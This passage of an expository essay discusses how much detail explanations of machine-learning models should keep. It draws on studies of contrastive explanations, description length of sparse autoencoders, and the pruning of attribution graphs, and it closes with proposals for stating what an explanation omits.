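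A poor choice of foil may explain some of the mixed preferences. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, because this was true for both methods. Winikoff suspects that many participants hadn't thought of tossing and wanted to know why the robot turned the pancake at that moment.

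Contrastive explanations may help more when they address something the user believes. Besch and Gerstenberg cite a 2025 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such explanations improved people's own decision-making, especially when the explanations anticipated their misconceptions.

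## Measuring how much detail an explanation should keep

Sparse and contrastive explanations both omit detail, but neither approach determines how much to omit. To decide, a designer has to weigh what readers gain from a shorter explanation against the information it leaves out.

### Testing a method at every level of detail

Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging an explanation method across the full range of its explanations, from the easiest to understand to the most complete. Suppose that with three factors, method A correctly predicts a program's output for 80 of 100 new inputs and method B for 70. With 20 factors, A reaches 85 and B reaches 98. Someone who compared the methods only at three factors would recommend A to everyone, even though B is better for an auditor who has time to read 20.

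Such curves are easy to draw for methods like LIME, because researchers can count the factors in the simplified model, run it on new inputs and check how closely it matches the original. Gilpin and colleagues also describe DeepRED, which turns a network into a decision tree that matches it closely but can be very large.

People's ratings are a poor guide to the right point on the curve. Gilpin and colleagues cite a warning that raters are strongly biased towards simple explanations, so researchers who rely on ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. For example, if an applicant's postcode is the fourth-largest factor in a loan decision, an explanation that lists only the three largest leaves out something the applicant might want to challenge. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to increase trust with a simplified description whose limitations users can't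 understand, and worse to optimise the description to hide undesirable properties.

The bias toward less detailed explanations isn't universal, since Ahn and colleagues' participants preferred the fullest one. But a high rating doesn't show what an explanation leaves out, however detailed it is.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, give more weight to the limits on what readers can understand. They cite a study in which people were less likely to understand charts from SHAP, a method that gives every input feature a numerical score, than simpler explanations. They argue that an incomplete picture may be more useful if people understand it properly, and suggest matching the explanation to the user's sophistication. For instance, a designer could group related features or list the important ones without numbers. This is compatible with Gilpin and colleagues' proposal,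 because the curve shows what is lost with each simplification.

The curve also depends on how researchers measure the loss. Covert and colleagues tested explanations of a network that recognises handwritten digits. They deleted the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured the average error, which should be high if those pixels really mattered. A deleted pixel needs some replacement, and they tried both zeros and a second network trained to cope with missing pixels. The explanations themselves also came from one of these two procedures:

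| Replacement used in the test | Error, explanation made with zeros | Error, explanation made with second network |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Second network | 0.47 | 3.15 |

Each explanation did better in the test that matched the way it was made. So a statement such as "these pixels account for most of the result" means little unless it includes how the researchers removed the other pixels.

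### Description length

Counting factors is a crude way to measure an explanation's length, because picking one factor from a million takes more information than picking one from ten. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) instead uses description length, the number of bits needed to send the explanation. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

One way to measure how much detail an explanation should keep is to imagine sending a network's activation vectors to a friend using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The sender transmits the SAE's dictionary once, then the active entries and their strengths for each vector. By the principle of minimum description length, the best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits while keeping its error below a chosen limit.

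A short code can still be unreadable, as anyone who opens a compressed file in a text editor will see. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Here e(z) is the explanation of a feature's activity z. The words "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" keep their meanings when combined into "the big blue bouncy ball". If features had to be understood in pairs, a dictionary with 16,384 entries would have about 134 million pairs to learn.

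An ordinary SAE meets this requirement because its decoder adds up the entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that one can understand the effect of changing a feature without knowing the others. This is true of the rebuilt vector, but not necessarily of what the network does with it. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1), where z₁ and z₂ are feature activations of 0 or 1. Neither feature alone activates the unit, but together they give it an activation of 1.

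### Fewer entries but a longer explanation

With a uniform code, every entry in the dictionary gets a label of the same length. If k entries are active, the dictionary has D entries, and each strength takes B bits, the description length is

k × (log₂ D + B)

A dictionary with 16,384 entries needs 14 bits per label, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. One with 1,048,576 entries needs 20. Suppose the larger dictionary can describe the same activation vector with fewer entries:

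| Size of dictionary | Active entries | Bits per label | Bits per strength | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 400 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 | 20 | 6 | 416 |

The second explanation is sparser but longer. A code that ignores the order of the entries would reduce the totals to about 339 and 372 bits, but the first explanation would still be shorter. Giving common entries shorter labels could change the result, depending on how often each entry is active.

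Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model. About 65 of its 25,000 entries are active per token, and identifying them and giving their strengths at 7 bits each takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations would take 5,376 bits. They also consider a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that one entry is always enough. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006, apparently because they multiplied two numbers that the formula adds. The SAE still has the shortest description, although it is the only one of the three that loses information.

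These figures leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, the dictionary for GPT-2 takes about 154 million bits. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token, so the savings match the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. That is very little text for a computer, but a person who wants to understand a single answer would put more effort into learning the dictionary than it would save them.

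Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on handwritten digits by comparing SAEs that differed in size but had the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active entries contained fragments of digits, while very large ones with few active entries contained almost complete digits, much like the training examples. The shortest descriptions came from a dictionary in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is encouraging because a person might also describe a digit by its strokes. However, the researchers judged the entries by eye, without testing whether people could use them, and digits are much simpler than photographs.

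Description length can also help decide when to split a feature. Suppose collars and leashes each appear in 10 per cent of photographs. One SAE has an entry for each. Another has three entries, for a collar alone, a leash alone, and both together. If an entry is either on or off and is on with probability p, the best code needs an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per photograph for it. Adding this up over the entries gives:

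| | Two entries: average number active | Two entries: bits | Three entries: average number active | Three entries: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear in 1% of photographs | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Both appear in 9% of photographs | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The three entries are sparser in both cases, so a designer who looked only at sparsity would always choose them. But they give a shorter description only if collars and leashes appear together in more than about 2.5 per cent of photographs, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance.

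### What a count of bits misses

A label takes 14 bits whether the reader recognises the entry as "floppy ear" or has never seen it before. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines description length relative to a background theory, so an explanation can in principle be shorter for someone who already knows more. But calculating this length for a particular person would require finding out which of the 16,384 entries that person knows.

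The code also spends as many bits on an entry that has no effect on the label as on the one that decided it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it mentions, its description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. In the example with the two dictionaries, the first measure favours the explanation with 16 entries and the second favours the one with 20. The third can differ from both, since a list of the first million even numbers is long but a short program can print it. They regard the choice of measure as an open problem.

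### Pruning a graph of a language model's computation

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic measured what they lost when they shortened a real explanation. They draw attribution graphs, which show how a language model arrives at its next token for a particular prompt. For example, their model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

The graph uses features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict a computing step's output from its input. Each node is a token of the prompt, a feature active at one position in the text, a possible output token, or an error term for what the transcoder's features don't account for.

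An edge is the direct effect of one node on another for this prompt. It equals the first node's activation times the weight between them, so an activation of 3 and a weight of 2 give an edge of 6. The edges that enter a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Suppose the output receives an edge of 6 from feature X and −2 from feature Y. X receives 3 from feature Z and 1 from feature W, and Y receives 2 from W. Leaving aside the nodes for the prompt's tokens, the rule works like this:

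1. Ignore the signs and divide each edge by the total that enters the same node. X then provides 0.75 of the output's input and Y provides 0.25. Z provides 0.75 of X's input and W provides 0.25. W provides all of Y's.
2. To find a node's influence, multiply the shares along each path to the output and add up the products. This gives 0.75 for X, 0.25 for Y, 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 for Z, and 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.44 for W.
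3. Keep the most influential nodes, as long as together they have no more than 80 per cent of the total influence. X and Z have 66 per cent. Adding W would bring this to 88 per cent, so the rule removes W and Y.
4. Score each remaining edge by its share times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the strongest edges that make up about 98 per cent of the total.

In this example, the rule removes the only feature that counted against the output.

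Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph manageable. An open-source software package, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, nevertheless uses the same two thresholds by default.

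The rule ignores signs, so two edges of 5 and −5 count as strong influences even though they cancel. Keeping 80 per cent of the influence therefore does not mean explaining 80 per cent of the output. To check whether influence is still a useful guide, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time for 20 prompts and measured the effect on other features. The rank correlation between influence and effect was 0.72, so influence is a fairly good guide to which features matter.

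They also calculate a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that the graph shows. Errors and pruned nodes count as missing. For one prompt, with another acronym, they report the scores at four thresholds. The last column divides the loss since the previous row by the number of nodes removed:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Completeness lost per node removed |
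|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0016 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.0043 |

This is close to the curve that Gilpin and colleagues ask for. The graph loses little with each of the first 99 nodes removed, and about ten times as much with each of the last 28. But the table covers only one prompt. It also doesn't show how much a reader gains from each reduction, because nobody measured how well people understood the four graphs.

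Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, instead fix the number of nodes and look for the part of a language model's graph that best approximates the model's full output. They find that a small part, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Explaining only those tokens may therefore require a much smaller graph than explaining the whole output.

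### Omissions that the completeness score doesn't cover

After pruning, the graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore pick out the parts they find most interesting and combine similar features by hand. For example, they merge three features that respond to "Digital" in different contexts into one box, because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym.

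They deliberately don't measure how much these hand-drawn diagrams leave out, because the diagrams often omit features that are "boring" but necessary, such as one that recognises a maths problem. This is a reasonable way to present a finding, but the completeness figures therefore apply to the pruned graph, not to the simpler diagram most readers will look at.

Other omissions happen before pruning. A mechanism called attention determines which earlier tokens a language model draws information from, and the graphs take this selection as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that the answer "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention selected that token because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

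The graphs also show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. Their inactivity helps explain why the model answers, but the graph leaves them out by default.

The completeness score covers only the inputs that the method traces, so neither kind of omission lowers it. A graph can score high and still miss the most interesting step. The score is more useful when the transcoder fails. When a request to write malware had scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the gap was at least visible.

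### Is leaving things out a defect?

Every step in this process makes the explanation less complete, which some critics consider a reason to reject such explanations altogether. Rudin (2019) argued that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions because explanations of them "must be wrong". In reply, Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that science has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions in a theory or model.

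A physicist might ignore air resistance when calculating how a steel ball rolls down a ramp. The result is slightly wrong, but it makes the effect of the slope easier to see. Philosophers who defend simplified explanations of AI systems argue similarly that an explanation can give people an adequate understanding of a network without matching it perfectly.

Other philosophers object that the false part of an idealisation adds convenience but no understanding. In their view, the physicist understands the ball through the true claims about gravity and the slope, and ignoring the air only makes the calculation easier.

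The two sides can agree that the calculation is useful, because physicists know roughly how large the error is and when it becomes serious. The same calculation would fail badly for a table-tennis ball in a strong wind. Researchers often don't know how large the error in an explanation of a neural network is, or when it becomes serious. The completeness score provides some of this information for a pruned graph, but a hand-drawn diagram has no equivalent score.

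Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat simplification as part of explaining. They argue that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. They also list several "explanatory virtues", properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true, including accuracy on existing data, success on new data, and simplicity. Some virtues conflict, so they suggest looking for explanations that can't become simpler without becoming less accurate.

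Lillicrap and Kording expect image recognition to depend on many details that follow no general principle. If they are right, simplicity may be a weaker sign of truth for neural networks than for physics. This is a reason to test simple explanations on new data, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recommend.

Another of their virtues gives a rule for when to add a detail. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

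log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If both terms are in bits, a detail is worth adding when it raises the first by more than it costs to state. Suppose a label for a unit reads "bird AND NOT water", and someone proposes adding "OR kite". Choosing one of 1,000 concepts and one of three connectives takes log₂ 3,000 ≈ 11.6 bits. The addition is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the observed activations more than 3,000 times as probable.

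This rule would exclude many coincidental improvements, but it doesn't keep an explanation short enough for a person, because it balances detail against evidence and not against how much a reader can take in. If an added term makes each of 1,000 independent observations 1 per cent more probable, it makes all of them together about 21,000 times as probable. With enough data, even a tiny improvement justifies another term.

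Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a method called compact proofs is promising because it measures accuracy and simplicity together. Researchers use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation allows a shorter proof of nearly the same value. If an explanation ignores something important, the guaranteed value will be lower or the proof longer. However, nobody yet knows how to obtain useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

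### What a shortened explanation should state

An explanation's purpose determines which details it can omit, so a shortened explanation should state its purpose. A graph that explains the most likely next token may leave out almost everything that affects only the other tokens' probabilities. The purpose also determines how to measure what the omissions lose. If the explanation is meant to account for a model's decision, their effect on the output matters more than how well the explanation reconstructs the activations.

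Whoever writes the explanation should also state who it is for. An explanation with 20 dictionary entries may be short for a researcher who has worked with that dictionary for months but useless to anyone else. Gilpin and colleagues' ethical objection likewise depends on whether the users can understand the explanation's limitations.

Finally, an explanation should report how much it omits and how that was measured, since Covert and colleagues' results reversed when they replaced the deleted pixels differently. It should also identify any part of the loss that has not been measured. A note on the acronym graph might read: "This graph is for researchers who study this model. It shows why the model produced this token for this prompt. It has 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. It does not explain attention."

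A person who has been refused a loan would find it more useful to know how often the explanation predicts the program's decisions than to see a completeness score of 0.70, which would mean nothing to them. A note to that person could read: "These three factors alone predict the program's decision correctly in 88 of 100 similar cases. The program also uses your postcode."

Readers may ignore such a note, as the participants in the music experiment ignored parts of their explanations. The sentence about the postcode would probably be most useful as a warning, like the one in the apartment experiments, placed beside the decisions that the postcode changed.
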